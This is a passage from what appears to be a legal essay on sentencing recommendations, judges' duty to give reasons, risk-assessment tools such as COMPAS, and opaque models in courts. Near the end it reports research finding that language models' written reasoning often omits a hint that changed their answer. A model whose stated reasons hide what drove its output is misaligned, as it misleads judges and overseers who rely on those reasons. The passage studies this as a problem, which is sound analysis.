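In the bottom row, each day added between 30 and 135 has a 45 percent chance of being a day too many, which counts double, and a 55 percent chance of correcting a sentence that is too short. Since 0.9 is more than 0.55, it is better to stop at 30. The best sentence drops from 135 days to 30 once a day too many counts about 1.2 times as much as a day too few. A fairly small preference for erring toward leniency can therefore cut the sentence by more than three quarters, even though nobody has changed their mind about which theory is likely to be right.

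### Freedom to go below but not above

This kind of preference supports a compromise in which judges may go below the recommendation but not above it. According to Ryberg, many theories set an upper limit on what an offender deserves without requiring that every offender receive it. On such a theory, a judge who sentences too harshly wrongs the offender, but one who goes lower for a good reason may wrong nobody. The compromise would also preserve judges as a check on harsh politics, which was Thomsen's concern. Unlike Virginia's purely voluntary guidelines, it would protect defendants from unusually severe judges.

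A ceiling would remove only some of the disparity. Suppose three judges would give 18, 24 and 30 months for the same crime and the recommendation is 24. With the ceiling they would give 18, 24 and 24, so the largest gap would fall from 12 months to 6. The remaining gap comes from differences in leniency, which judges may not show fairly. Some judges in Virginia were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. A ceiling would not correct such unfairness, because judges could still choose who gets a downward departure.

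The compromise also works badly with a model that learns from new sentences. The three judges now average 22 months, so after retraining the ceiling drops to 22. They then give 18, 22 and 22, the average falls to 20.7, and so on until everybody gives 18. The most lenient judge has then set the sentence for the whole court, without anyone having decided that this should happen. A one-way rule therefore needs a ceiling that a public body chooses and defends, not a running average. That body might be tempted to set the ceiling high, assuming that judges will sentence below it.

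In the United States, a binding ceiling would also bring back the problem in *Blakely*, because a jury would generally have to find any fact that raised the ceiling.

Victims and prosecutors would object most strongly to cases in which the formula has missed something terrible. A softer version could meet much of this objection by letting the judge go above the recommendation only because of a proven fact that the formula left out. If a sentencing formula used no more information than Harris County's bail data contained, the judge could give a longer sentence to the man who hit his baby, but not to an ordinary burglar just because the judge thought the recommended sentence was too short for the crime.

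## Giving reasons for following or departing from a recommendation

A rule that lets a judge exceed a recommendation only because of a fact the formula left out works only if the judge names that fact. The duty to give reasons is a court's legal duty to explain its decision fully enough for the parties to understand it and for a higher court to review it. Most legal systems impose some version of this duty at sentencing, but many require more explanation from a judge who departs from a recommendation than from one who follows it.

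### What reasons are for

Reasons matter first to the defendant. If a robber gets 30 months when his partner got 18, hearing that the partner only kept watch lets him judge whether to appeal, though he may still resent the difference. If he does appeal, the court can check the judge's reasoning. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a risk score, Justice Abrahamson wrote that a record of this reasoning also makes the sentence understandable to the public.

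Giving reasons may also improve the decision. A judge who has to write down why a burglar deserves four years may notice that the grounds only support three. This benefit is the least certain, because a judge who has already settled on four years may look only for arguments that support that sentence.

An explanation that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. The defendant needs something short and plain, while the appeal court needs the findings and the calculation. A researcher looking for bias needs the same items recorded in every case. US federal judges therefore explain the sentence aloud and complete a form for the Sentencing Commission. Courts normally keep this form out of the public file.

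### The minimum in European human rights law

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial without mentioning reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has derived a duty to give reasons from it. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a military court convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets and gave its judgment in a summary that omitted findings he needed for his appeal. He had five days to appeal, so he had to guess at the grounds, and the next court rejected his appeal as too vague. The European Court held that courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the accused to use a right of appeal effectively.

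How fully a court must give its reasons depends on the decision. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that his landlord sued too late, and the appeal court never mentioned the point. A court need not answer every argument, but this one could have decided the case, and nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected it or overlooked it. *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999) allows an appeal court that dismisses an appeal to endorse the lower court's reasons instead of writing its own.

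Even a jury verdict without reasons can satisfy Article 6 if the accused can understand it another way, for example from precise questions the judge put to the jury. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the jury answered 32 questions with a yes or a no. Only four concerned Taxquet, and he could not tell from the answers which evidence had persuaded the jurors, so the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

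None of these cases involved a recommended sentence, and together they set a fairly low minimum for the reasons a judge must give. A judge who said only "the program recommends 26 months and I agree" would probably fall below that minimum if the defendant had made a serious argument for a shorter sentence, but might meet it otherwise.

### What national laws ask of the sentencing judge

| System | Reasons for following | Reasons for departing |
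|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Spoken reasons, often brief | Specific reasons, spoken and in writing |
| England and Wales | Spoken reasons that identify the guideline and explain how the court followed it | The same, and why following it would be contrary to the interests of justice |
| Virginia | A statement that the judge considered the guidelines | A written explanation |
| South Korea | No special explanation | Reasons for the sentence in the written judgment, except in summary proceedings |
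| Japan | No special explanation | Concrete and persuasive grounds for leaving the trend of past sentences |

In the US, section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code requires judges to give spoken reasons for every sentence, but they need a specific reason for choosing one point within the guideline range only if the range spans more than 24 months. The range of 24–30 months for the robber who pleaded guilty spans six, so a judge can choose 30 over 24 without explaining that choice in particular. A judge who chooses 22 must give a specific reason and repeat it in writing, even though 22 is only two months below the range.

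In *Gall*, the Supreme Court said that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one.

*Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018) shows that a judge may need to give very little explanation for a sentence within the guideline range. After the Sentencing Commission lowered the ranges for drug crimes, Adaucto Chavez-Meza asked a judge to cut his sentence from 135 months to 108, the bottom of his new range. The judge cut it to 114. He certified on a printed form that he had considered the request and the relevant legal factors, but the form's wording would have fitted any other sentence in the range equally well. The Supreme Court still upheld the order by five votes to three, partly because the case was simple and the same judge had explained the original sentence.

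English law comes closer to treating following and departing equally. Under section 52 of the Sentencing Act 2020, the court must give its reasons in ordinary language and general terms, identify any relevant guideline and explain how it met its duty to follow it. A judge who follows the guideline must therefore also explain the decision, such as why the offence belongs in one category and not the next.

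No appeal court reviews Virginia judges' written explanations, so they are mainly useful to the state's sentencing commission, which counts the reasons judges give. South Korea's guidelines are not binding, but the law directs judges to respect them and to give reasons in the judgment when they depart from them.

Japan has no official sentencing table, but its courts compare a case with past sentences for similar crimes. In July 2014, its Supreme Court considered the case of two parents whose abuse had killed their young daughter. Prosecutors had asked for ten years each, but a panel of professional and lay judges imposed fifteen, and the High Court upheld this. The Supreme Court accepted that a panel with lay members may depart from the sentencing trend, but required concrete and persuasive grounds for doing so. It found none and reduced the sentences to ten years for the father and eight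 for the mother. The requirement to give reasons limited the sentence itself in this case, since a longer explanation of the same view would probably not have justified fifteen years.

### Why following is cheaper

Suppose judges must explain any departure from a recommended sentence, and one judge will do so only when the recommendation seems wrong by more than three months. If the recommendation is a range of 24–30 months, the judge will give 24 when 22 seems right, but will give 20 when 20 seems right. If software instead recommends a single figure of 26, the judge will give 26 whenever the right sentence seems to be between 23 and 29. The duty to explain is meant to make judges think before they depart, but here it leads a judge who has already thought and disagreed to follow the recommendation anyway.

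The court's records then overstate how well the recommendation fits, because small disagreements go unrecorded. A model retrained on those sentences will treat 26 as correct. The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. Kentucky's bail judges needed only a few words to override a recommendation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how judges would respond to a duty to write several paragraphs.

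One defence of unequal duties is that a judge who follows an official guideline relies on reasons that somebody else has given, much as the appeal court in *García Ruiz* could endorse the judgment below. The defence works fairly well for the US federal guidelines, because the Sentencing Commission publishes its reasons for changing them. It fails for a model that outputs only a number, and for a tool whose maker keeps the weights secret, because in both cases nobody has given reasons for the judge to rely on.

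A stronger defence of requiring reasons is that unexplained departures hide bias. A judge who may sentence below the recommended range without explanation can do so for defendants who remind him of his son. If he has to write down his reasons each time, a supervisor or researcher can compare them across hundreds of cases.

But a file of departures shows only part of the pattern. Suppose a judge sentences 100 white and 100 Black defendants with the same recommendation and similar facts, and gives a shorter sentence than recommended to 30 of the white defendants and 10 of the Black ones. The file holds 40 explanations, each perhaps sensible. The unfairness lies in the 90 cases where a Black defendant received the recommended sentence, which the judge did not explain.

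The alternative is to require reasons both for following a recommendation and for departing from it. In federal courts this would take less time than one might expect. Judges sentenced within the guideline range in about 34,000 cases in fiscal 2025, and ten more minutes of explanation in each would take some 5,700 hours, about as many as three judges work in a year. The extra time would be much harder to find in a busy local court, where three more minutes in each of 60 short hearings would add three hours to the day. Judges there would probably respond with a stock paragraph.

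Judges can have the same duty to explain following a recommendation as departing from it without having to write explanations of equal length. *Ruiz Torija* suggests a better basis for deciding how much to write, which is whether a party has raised an argument that could change the result. If both sides accept 26 months, two sentences may be enough. If the defence makes a serious case for probation, the judge should answer it at the same length whether accepting or rejecting it.

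### *State v. Loomis*

Loomis is the leading American case on what a judge must say after seeing a risk score. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the five charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them, and the judge believed the prosecutors' account of the shooting over Loomis's.

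The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant for setting the sentence, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them for that purpose. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". A footnote in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives the sentence as six years in prison followed by five under supervision. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

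Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, claiming three violations of his constitutional right to due process. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its maker kept the method secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims. It said that Loomis could check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the record of twelve earlier arrests. It accepted that a score describes a group and not a person, and noted that someone who has never been violent can score high on the violence scale. But it thought a judge could still sentence a defendant as an individual if the score was one factor among several. It also held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the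 judge relied on his sex.

The court then limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must set out the limits and warn the judge that:

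- the maker has refused to disclose how the tool weights its factors and calculates its scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
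- its developers made it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The justices agreed on the result, but two of them said more about reasons. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required the judge to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also admitted that the Supreme Court had struggled to understand COMPAS and had got few answers from the lawyers at the hearing, so her requirement seems demanding for a trial judge with a full caseload.

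The limits are also hard to reconcile with one use the court approved, which was diverting people with low scores from prison. Suppose two men would otherwise go to prison for the same crime, and the judge diverts only the one with the low score. The score has then determined which of them goes to prison, whatever other reasons the judge lists. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* also doubts that judges will find the warnings easy to follow in practice.

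### Reasons found afterwards

The trial judge in Loomis's case said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the COMPAS scores, and that he had used them only to corroborate what the other facts already showed. The Supreme Court accepted this explanation. Loomis's lawyer had made it easier to accept by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

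Requiring a judge to name independent factors can show whether those factors could support the sentence, but not whether they led the judge to choose it. One judge might decide on prison because of the crime and the defendant's record, and only then read the score. Another might lean towards probation, change her mind after reading the score, and cite the crime and the record. Their explanations may be identical and both satisfy the rule, although only the second defendant went to prison because of the score. Nearly every criminal file contains a serious fact or a bad record, so a judge will seldom lack a factor to cite.

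The second judge may be sincere, as Englich's junior lawyers were when most of them called the dice irrelevant. A judge's later assurance that a score made no difference is about as trustworthy as theirs. A dated note of the intended sentence, written before the judge saw the score, would be far better evidence.

Factors that the score already contains are also not fully "independent" of it. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites Loomis's record and then treats the score as confirmation has partly counted the record twice. For example, suppose a judge starts with even odds that a man will reoffend, and his record multiplies the odds by 1.5. The judge's estimate of the risk is then 60 percent. If the score reflects only the same record, but the judge treats it as new evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 2.25 and the estimate to 69 percent.

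Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it doesn't remove the difficulty. Judges have reason to read a score only if it can change a sentence, and if it can, it will be the deciding factor in some close cases, where the judge will have relied on it in the ordinary sense. *Artificial Administration in Action*, an essay on the case, describes the decision as a compromise that keeps sentencing a matter of moral judgment while letting a tool inform it, and suggests that automation bias may prevent the compromise from lasting.

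The duty to give reasons still guards against some bad sentences, because a judge who can cite only the score must impose a different sentence or face reversal. Abrahamson's version would guard against more, because it requires judges to explain why a score fits the particular defendant, which they can't do by citing the seriousness of the crime.

### Indiana and Canada

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar position six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, who was 20, had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. The trial judge twice mentioned his high scores for reoffending and substance dependence during the hearing, and sentenced him to six years with two suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it, including his long record, his dishonesty and the fact that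 he was already on probation. It held that a score may inform a sentence but may not replace the judge's own evaluation. According to the passage that the Wisconsin court later quoted, a score may help decide how someone serves a sentence but not its overall length.

In the transcript, which has a gap, the judge mentions a high risk of reoffending, then says "according to the" two tests, and then says there are a number of things to do. The court reporter's punctuation left it unclear whether the tests supported the finding of high risk or the plan for treatment, so the difference between a questionable use of the scores and an approved one could depend on a full stop. Written reasons would have avoided this ambiguity.

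Indiana also shows that a system can require judges to give reasons both when they follow a recommendation and when they depart from it. The legislature sets an advisory sentence for each offence. Judges may impose any sentence between the statutory minimum and maximum, but must give reasonably detailed reasons for whichever sentence they choose. Risk scores have no special status either. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) summarises a companion case in which the trial judge disregarded a low score. The Supreme Court found no error because a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance.

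Both American courts put most of the burden on the sentencing judge, while Canada's highest court put it on the agency that uses the tools. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tests that the federal prison service used to assess his risk. The results could affect his security classification, his parole hearings and his chances of a temporary absence. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018), Ewert complained that developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research supported using them on people like him.

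The law required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), the authorities must show that such tools work for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not first have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The vote was 7–2. In practice, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), the prison service must check the tools or stop using them.

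*Ewert* rests on a statute about prisons and does not govern what a judge says at sentencing, but it exposes a weakness in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court knew that nobody had finished testing COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and it responded by requiring a warning. If the tool overstates risk there by ten percentage points, a judge who reads the warning still does not know whether to adjust the estimate or by how much. Giving reasons cannot correct an estimate that the judge cannot check, so somebody has to test the tool before the duty to explain can do much good.

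### The judge's remarks in *Horcasitas*

The decision in *State v. Horcasitas*, issued on September 30, 2026, depended on the judge's remarks at sentencing. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister played an AI-generated video in which her brother's likeness expressed forgiveness in words she had written. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, Judge Todd Lang said that he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, although the prosecution had sought only nine, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

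The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the court objected that the video presented the sister's imagined words as if they came from the victim. Everyone in the courtroom knew a computer had made the likeness, but the court held that disclosing this did not cure the fault. *Loomis*, by contrast, depends heavily on the idea that a warning makes doubtful material safe to consider.

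The video proposed no sentence, so it was not a recommendation, but the case is relevant for how the court inferred that Lang had relied on it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'* reports that the court could not tell from the record exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but found that "there is no question it played a role". Lang had praised the video shortly before passing sentence and never said whether it had affected the length. The trial judge in Loomis's case had also cited the disputed material, but he was allowed to consider it and later said that it had not affected the sentence.

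Even with Lang's remarks, the direction of the effect is puzzling, since Pelkey's AI likeness spoke of forgiveness and the sentence exceeded the prosecution's request. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that Lang said he had not heard the victim ask for the maximum, which was ten and a half years. Perhaps the video made the loss more vivid. Newsday's account of the 2025 hearing quotes Lang telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", which suggests he understood that the words were theirs.

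The ruling may discourage judges from saying what influenced them. If Lang had watched the video in silence and then cited the seriousness of the crime, the appeal court would have had much less to go on, though the video might have influenced him just as strongly. A judge who looks at a chatbot's proposed sentence has the same reason to keep quiet about it. A duty to disclose every recommendation the judge saw, whether or not the judge followed it, would make silence less attractive. By the end of October 2026, prosecutors in the Arizona case were appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

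### Two model explanations

The case of the robber with a recommended range of 24–30 months can show what adequate reasons might look like. In the first version, the judge follows the recommendation.

> The guidelines recommend 24 to 30 months, and I impose 26. That range reflects the robbery, your clean record and your guilty plea. Your lawyer asks for probation because your mother depends on you. I accept that she needs care, but your sister has moved in with her and says she can stay. You watched the shop for a week and chose an hour when the cashier would be alone. Probation would not reflect that much planning. I go two months above the bottom of the range because the cashier is still too frightened to return to work.

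The explanation answers the defendant's best argument, so he knows that the judge heard it and why it failed. He can also challenge the explanation. If his sister never agreed to stay, his lawyer can say so on appeal. The judge explains the choice of 26 months over 24, which federal law would not require for so narrow a range. A judge who said only that 26 months was appropriate "having considered all relevant factors" would have told him nothing specific to his case. The judge also makes no claim about what the sentence would have been without the guidelines, since nobody could check such a claim.

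In the second version, the facts are different and the judge departs.

> The guidelines recommend 24 to 30 months, and I impose 15. The range already includes credit for pleading guilty, so I add none. It includes none for going to the police the next morning, before anyone suspected you, and handing back all the money. I take that as a sign that you are less likely to do this again, and it spared the cashier months of wondering who you were. The prosecutor says a short sentence will encourage others. I have kept a prison term for that reason, and because you threatened the cashier. If the police had found you first, I would have imposed 24 months.

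This judge names a fact, says that the range did not count it, and connects it to aims that the law recognises. Mentioning the plea guards against rewarding the same remorse twice, the error that worried the Australian judges in *Wong*. The judge also explains both the size and the direction of the departure, as *Gall* requires. Nine months for coming forward is a judgment that nobody can derive, and another judge might have allowed four, but the figure and the reason for it are now on the record.

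Either explanation could hide another motive, such as sympathy for a defendant who looked respectable. The last line of the second explanation makes such a motive easier to detect, because it commits the judge to a view about other cases. If the next robber who turns himself in gets 24 months from the same judge, his lawyer can quote that line in court and ask what was different.

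## Giving reasons when the recommendation or the draft judgment comes from an opaque model

The judge who gave the robber 26 months could point to his planning and to the cashier's fear. Suppose a model had proposed 40 months and the robber asked why. The court owes him a justification, meaning the reasons why 40 months is the right sentence in law. To check that the justification is sound, the court may also need a causal explanation of what made the model output 40.

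A very simple model might start every robbery at 24 months, then add 8 for a weapon, 5 for an injured victim and 3 if the defendant has no settled address. When all three apply, it recommends 40 months. Those figures fully explain what produced the recommendation, but they don't yet justify it. The judge still has to ask whether each item is a proper ground for punishment and whether its size is right. Lacking a settled address does not make a robbery worse, so a judge who can see the weights would take off those 3 months and start from 37.

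A judge who sees only the total cannot do this. She might write a sensible paragraph about the weapon and the injury and impose 40 months, not knowing that three of them were for homelessness. Or she might add four months for the weapon, not knowing that the model had already added eight. An appeal court would find nothing wrong with her reasons in either case.

A judge who decides the sentence from the facts alone doesn't need to know how the model works, because she isn't relying on it. But once she has seen its recommendation, she can rarely be sure it didn't influence her.

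### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

A model may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex for anyone to follow, or because the judge lacks the training to understand it, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to remove, at least technically. The maker of COMPAS could publish the tool's weights. A court service could require disclosure before buying a tool, or a judge could order the maker to show the formula to the defence in confidence.

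Disclosure helps much less when a model is opaque because it is complex. Some companies publish every weight of their language models, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers why a robber's file led to 40 months rather than 36. A court can avoid the problem by using a simpler model, or it can have experts test the complex one on many files, varying one fact at a time to see how the output changes. These tests show what the model tends to do, but they can miss a combination of facts that nobody thought to try.

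Even a simple, public tool can be opaque to a judge who has not been trained to use it. The judge may read a score of 8 out of 10 as an 80 percent chance of reoffending. If the scale sorts people into ten equal groups, the score means only that the defendant scored higher than about 70 percent of the comparison group, and his actual risk might be 30 percent. Publishing the formula would not correct this misreading, but training would. So might a report that states the risk in plain words or an independent expert whom the judge can question.

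### The case for interpretable models only

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, and Brandon Garrett, a law professor, argue that criminal courts should use only interpretable models, whose factors and weights people can see and understand. Manchanda and colleagues restate the argument in the Houston bail study, in which Rudin and Garrett both took part. They say that black boxes, meaning complicated or proprietary formulas, raise serious constitutional concerns and that nobody has shown them to be better than interpretable models. They also want a human to be able to step in when the formula is sound but the data are wrong, because errors are common in criminal justice records.

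Kentucky's old bail score shows the practical advantage of a transparent formula. If a clerk wrongly recorded an earlier felony conviction for a defendant with 13 points, his total rose to 14 and he lost the recommendation for release. A defence lawyer who had the questions and points could find the mistake and work out its effect by hand. If the score came from a model that combined hundreds of facts in ways nobody could follow, the lawyer might still spot the false conviction, but would need somebody to rerun the model to learn whether it had changed the recommendation.

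The main objection to requiring simple models is that complex ones may predict better, and less accurate predictions would mean more crime or more needless imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that complex models predict better. These models improve predictions most when the data contain nonlinear patterns, such as a factor that matters only for the young, but the short lists of facts used in risk scores may contain few such patterns. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model predicted only slightly better than the official score. Out of 1,000 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would rank about 12 more pairs correctly. That improvement seems too small to justify using a score that a defendant can no longer check.

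In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a complex model outperformed New York's bail judges. The model combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The result does not show that this complexity was necessary, because a short formula might also have outperformed the judges.

Better evidence could still justify using opaque models to predict risk. A language model that read psychiatric reports might pick up warning signs that no checklist records. If using it prevented many violent crimes, a ban on opaque models would allow those crimes to happen, and the right to check a score would have to be important enough to justify that harm. This argument is very weak when a model proposes a sentence, because no later event shows that 40 months was correct. A complex model might imitate past judges more closely, but a court gains little from a closer imitation that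 nobody can examine.

Interpretable models can also be unfair. Everyone could see that Kentucky's score added two points for having no settled local address, but that did not make it fair to hold a person's housing against him. Visible weights let people dispute a recommendation, but they do not ensure that a valid objection succeeds.

### What a defendant needs to contest a recommendation

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals had to decide how much of a risk assessment a defendant may see. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the state's guidelines called for probation. He was classified as high risk under the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. His lawyer argued that this classification did not fit a man with no violent record and no alcohol or drug problem, and asked to see the completed assessment.

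Walls received only the cover page, which gave numbers under general headings. The trial judge refused him the rest, reasoning that the law gave him access to "diagnostic" reports, which only a medical provider could write. The judge then placed him under community corrections, a form of supervision that Kansas reserved for people the tool rated at moderate risk or higher.

The appeal court vacated the sentence. It held that both the statute and constitutional due process entitled Walls to see the questions, his answers and the score for each. The due process claim was unusually strong because the judge could not have ordered community corrections without a high enough score, so a number Walls could not examine was a legal condition of his sentence. But the opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and it concerned the terms of probation rather than the length of a prison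 sentence. The court also excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls had not asked for any.

Seeing the questions and answers lets a defendant correct the inputs. If the form recorded a drinking problem that Walls never had, his lawyer could prove the entry wrong. With the weights, the lawyer can also see which mistakes matter enough to contest, and whether the score already includes something that the prosecutor is about to raise again. Loomis could check his answers but not the weights, so he could find an error without knowing whether it had affected his score.

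A defendant whose data are all correct may still want to argue that the tool is unreliable, and he needs its error rates to do so. A single accuracy figure can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95 percent of the time. It is more useful to know how often the label given to this defendant turns out wrong. If a tool labels 200 people high-risk and 80 of them reoffend, the label is wrong for the other 120, or 60 percent of those labelled. The defendant should also know whether predicted risks match what later happened, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies report this.

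When a model proposes a sentence, error rates of this kind do not exist, and comparison cases matter more. Suppose the model proposed 40 months because the ten most similar robberies in its data led to sentences of about that length. If the lawyer can read those cases and finds that eight of the robbers had guns while her client had none, she has a good argument for a shorter sentence. She could make the same argument about precedents in any court. If the model cannot identify the cases behind its figure, the court could at least let her search the model's training data for similar cases.

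### A refused telephone contract

The fullest recent ruling on what people may learn about an automated decision concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract for ten euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. Since that score did not fit the refusal, she could hardly tell what to contest.

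The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gave CK, whose data the company had processed, a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

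The ruling addresses all the forms of opacity described above. A company must give an explanation in plain language, even when the system is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Having a court review the secret and decide what to disclose is a sensible compromise for sentencing too, but it protects a defendant properly only if the judge can understand the information or has an expert who can.

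Telling people what would have changed the result is useful, but it can hide a cause. Suppose a tool labels anyone high-risk who is under 21 or has at least three convictions, and the defendant is 20 with four convictions. He would still be high-risk if he were 30, or if he had no convictions. Changing one fact at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, although together they determine the label. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt these disclosures as the minimum. For a person facing prison, something close to them seems right, along with a plain summary.

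The ruling does not give defendants that right, because it interprets the GDPR, which does not cover the work of criminal courts. A separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, governs personal data in criminal justice, and its provision on access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. Also, when a judge reads a recommendation and then decides, the decision is formally not made solely by a machine. However, in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the court treated a score as itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to make the final decision, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

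### Human judges are opaque too

Vincent Chiao, who proposed showing judges how their colleagues sentence, has also questioned the assumption that human judges are more transparent than algorithms. Judges write reasons to justify a sentence to readers, and nobody can observe the thinking that produced it. If courts accept reasons from judges who may be as wrong about their own motives as the junior lawyers who threw dice, demanding more from a machine can look like prejudice.

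The Houston study shows how hard it is to work out the rule a person follows from their decisions alone. Manchanda and colleagues found 1,188 short decision trees that fitted one magistrate's record about equally well, and 40 for another. Equally accurate trees can use different facts. Even thousands of decisions therefore leave many possible accounts of how the magistrates decided, and a single decision leaves far more.

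This is a good objection to rejecting a model merely because nobody can trace its workings, but it doesn't justify a lower standard for machines. An expert can test whether a defendant's address affects a model's output by running the same file twice with only the address changed. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first file. It is reasonable to require this causal check only for models, since for them it is possible and fairly easy.

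The number of people affected matters too. One judge's hidden habit affects only the people in that judge's courtroom, but if a hidden fault in a model adds two months to each of 10,000 sentences, the total is nearly 1,700 extra years in prison. Individual judges' faults can also partly cancel out across a court system, whereas a shared model repeats the same fault everywhere.

Chiao's point is stronger as a reason to expect more of judges. Judges cannot give a full causal account of each sentence they impose, so demanding one would be pointless. But a court can compare a judge's decisions across hundreds of cases, as researchers did with the Houston magistrates, and ask about a pattern missing from the judge's stated reasons. Reasons in a single case cannot reveal such a pattern, whether a person or a program produced the sentence.

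Even if we could verify exactly what caused a sentence, the judge would still have to justify it. Suppose a brain scan showed that the defendant's remorse had led the judge to take four months off the sentence. The prosecutor could still ask why remorse deserved four months, and the judge would have to give a reason that the scan could not provide.

### When the model also writes the reasons

A language model can seem less opaque because it will give reasons for whatever sentence it proposes, but those reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at that sentence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's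 R1 did so about 39 percent of the time.

These were exam questions, and newer models may do better or worse, but the same test would suit sentencing. A researcher could take a robber's file, add a newspaper column calling for harsher sentences, and check whether the proposed term rises and whether the stated reasons include the column. If the term rises from 30 months to 40 and the only stated reason is the weapon, the reasons are not a causal explanation of the 40-month term.

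The model's stated reasons might still be a good justification, because the soundness of an argument about, for example, the use of a weapon doesn't depend on why it was written. But a fluent paragraph can make a recommended sentence look better supported than it is. A judge could ask the same model to defend a different sentence, such as 25 months, and would probably get an equally fluent paragraph. If both paragraphs persuade her, that shows only that the model writes well, and she still has to choose between the two sentences herself.

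### Adopting a text that a machine wrote

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge or a machine had decided a health claim, and whether the decision had proper reasons. The mother of an autistic boy wanted his health insurer to waive its charges and pay for his transport to therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld an order in the boy's favour and included in the judgment questions he had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers.

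The court held that the judge had not handed over his function, mainly because he had decided the case before he used ChatGPT. By then he had set out in his judgment his position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts. The court found that he had protected the boy's privacy by leaving personal data out of his questions, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It told judges to follow twelve principles, including human control, verification and not substituting a machine for human reasoning, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance.

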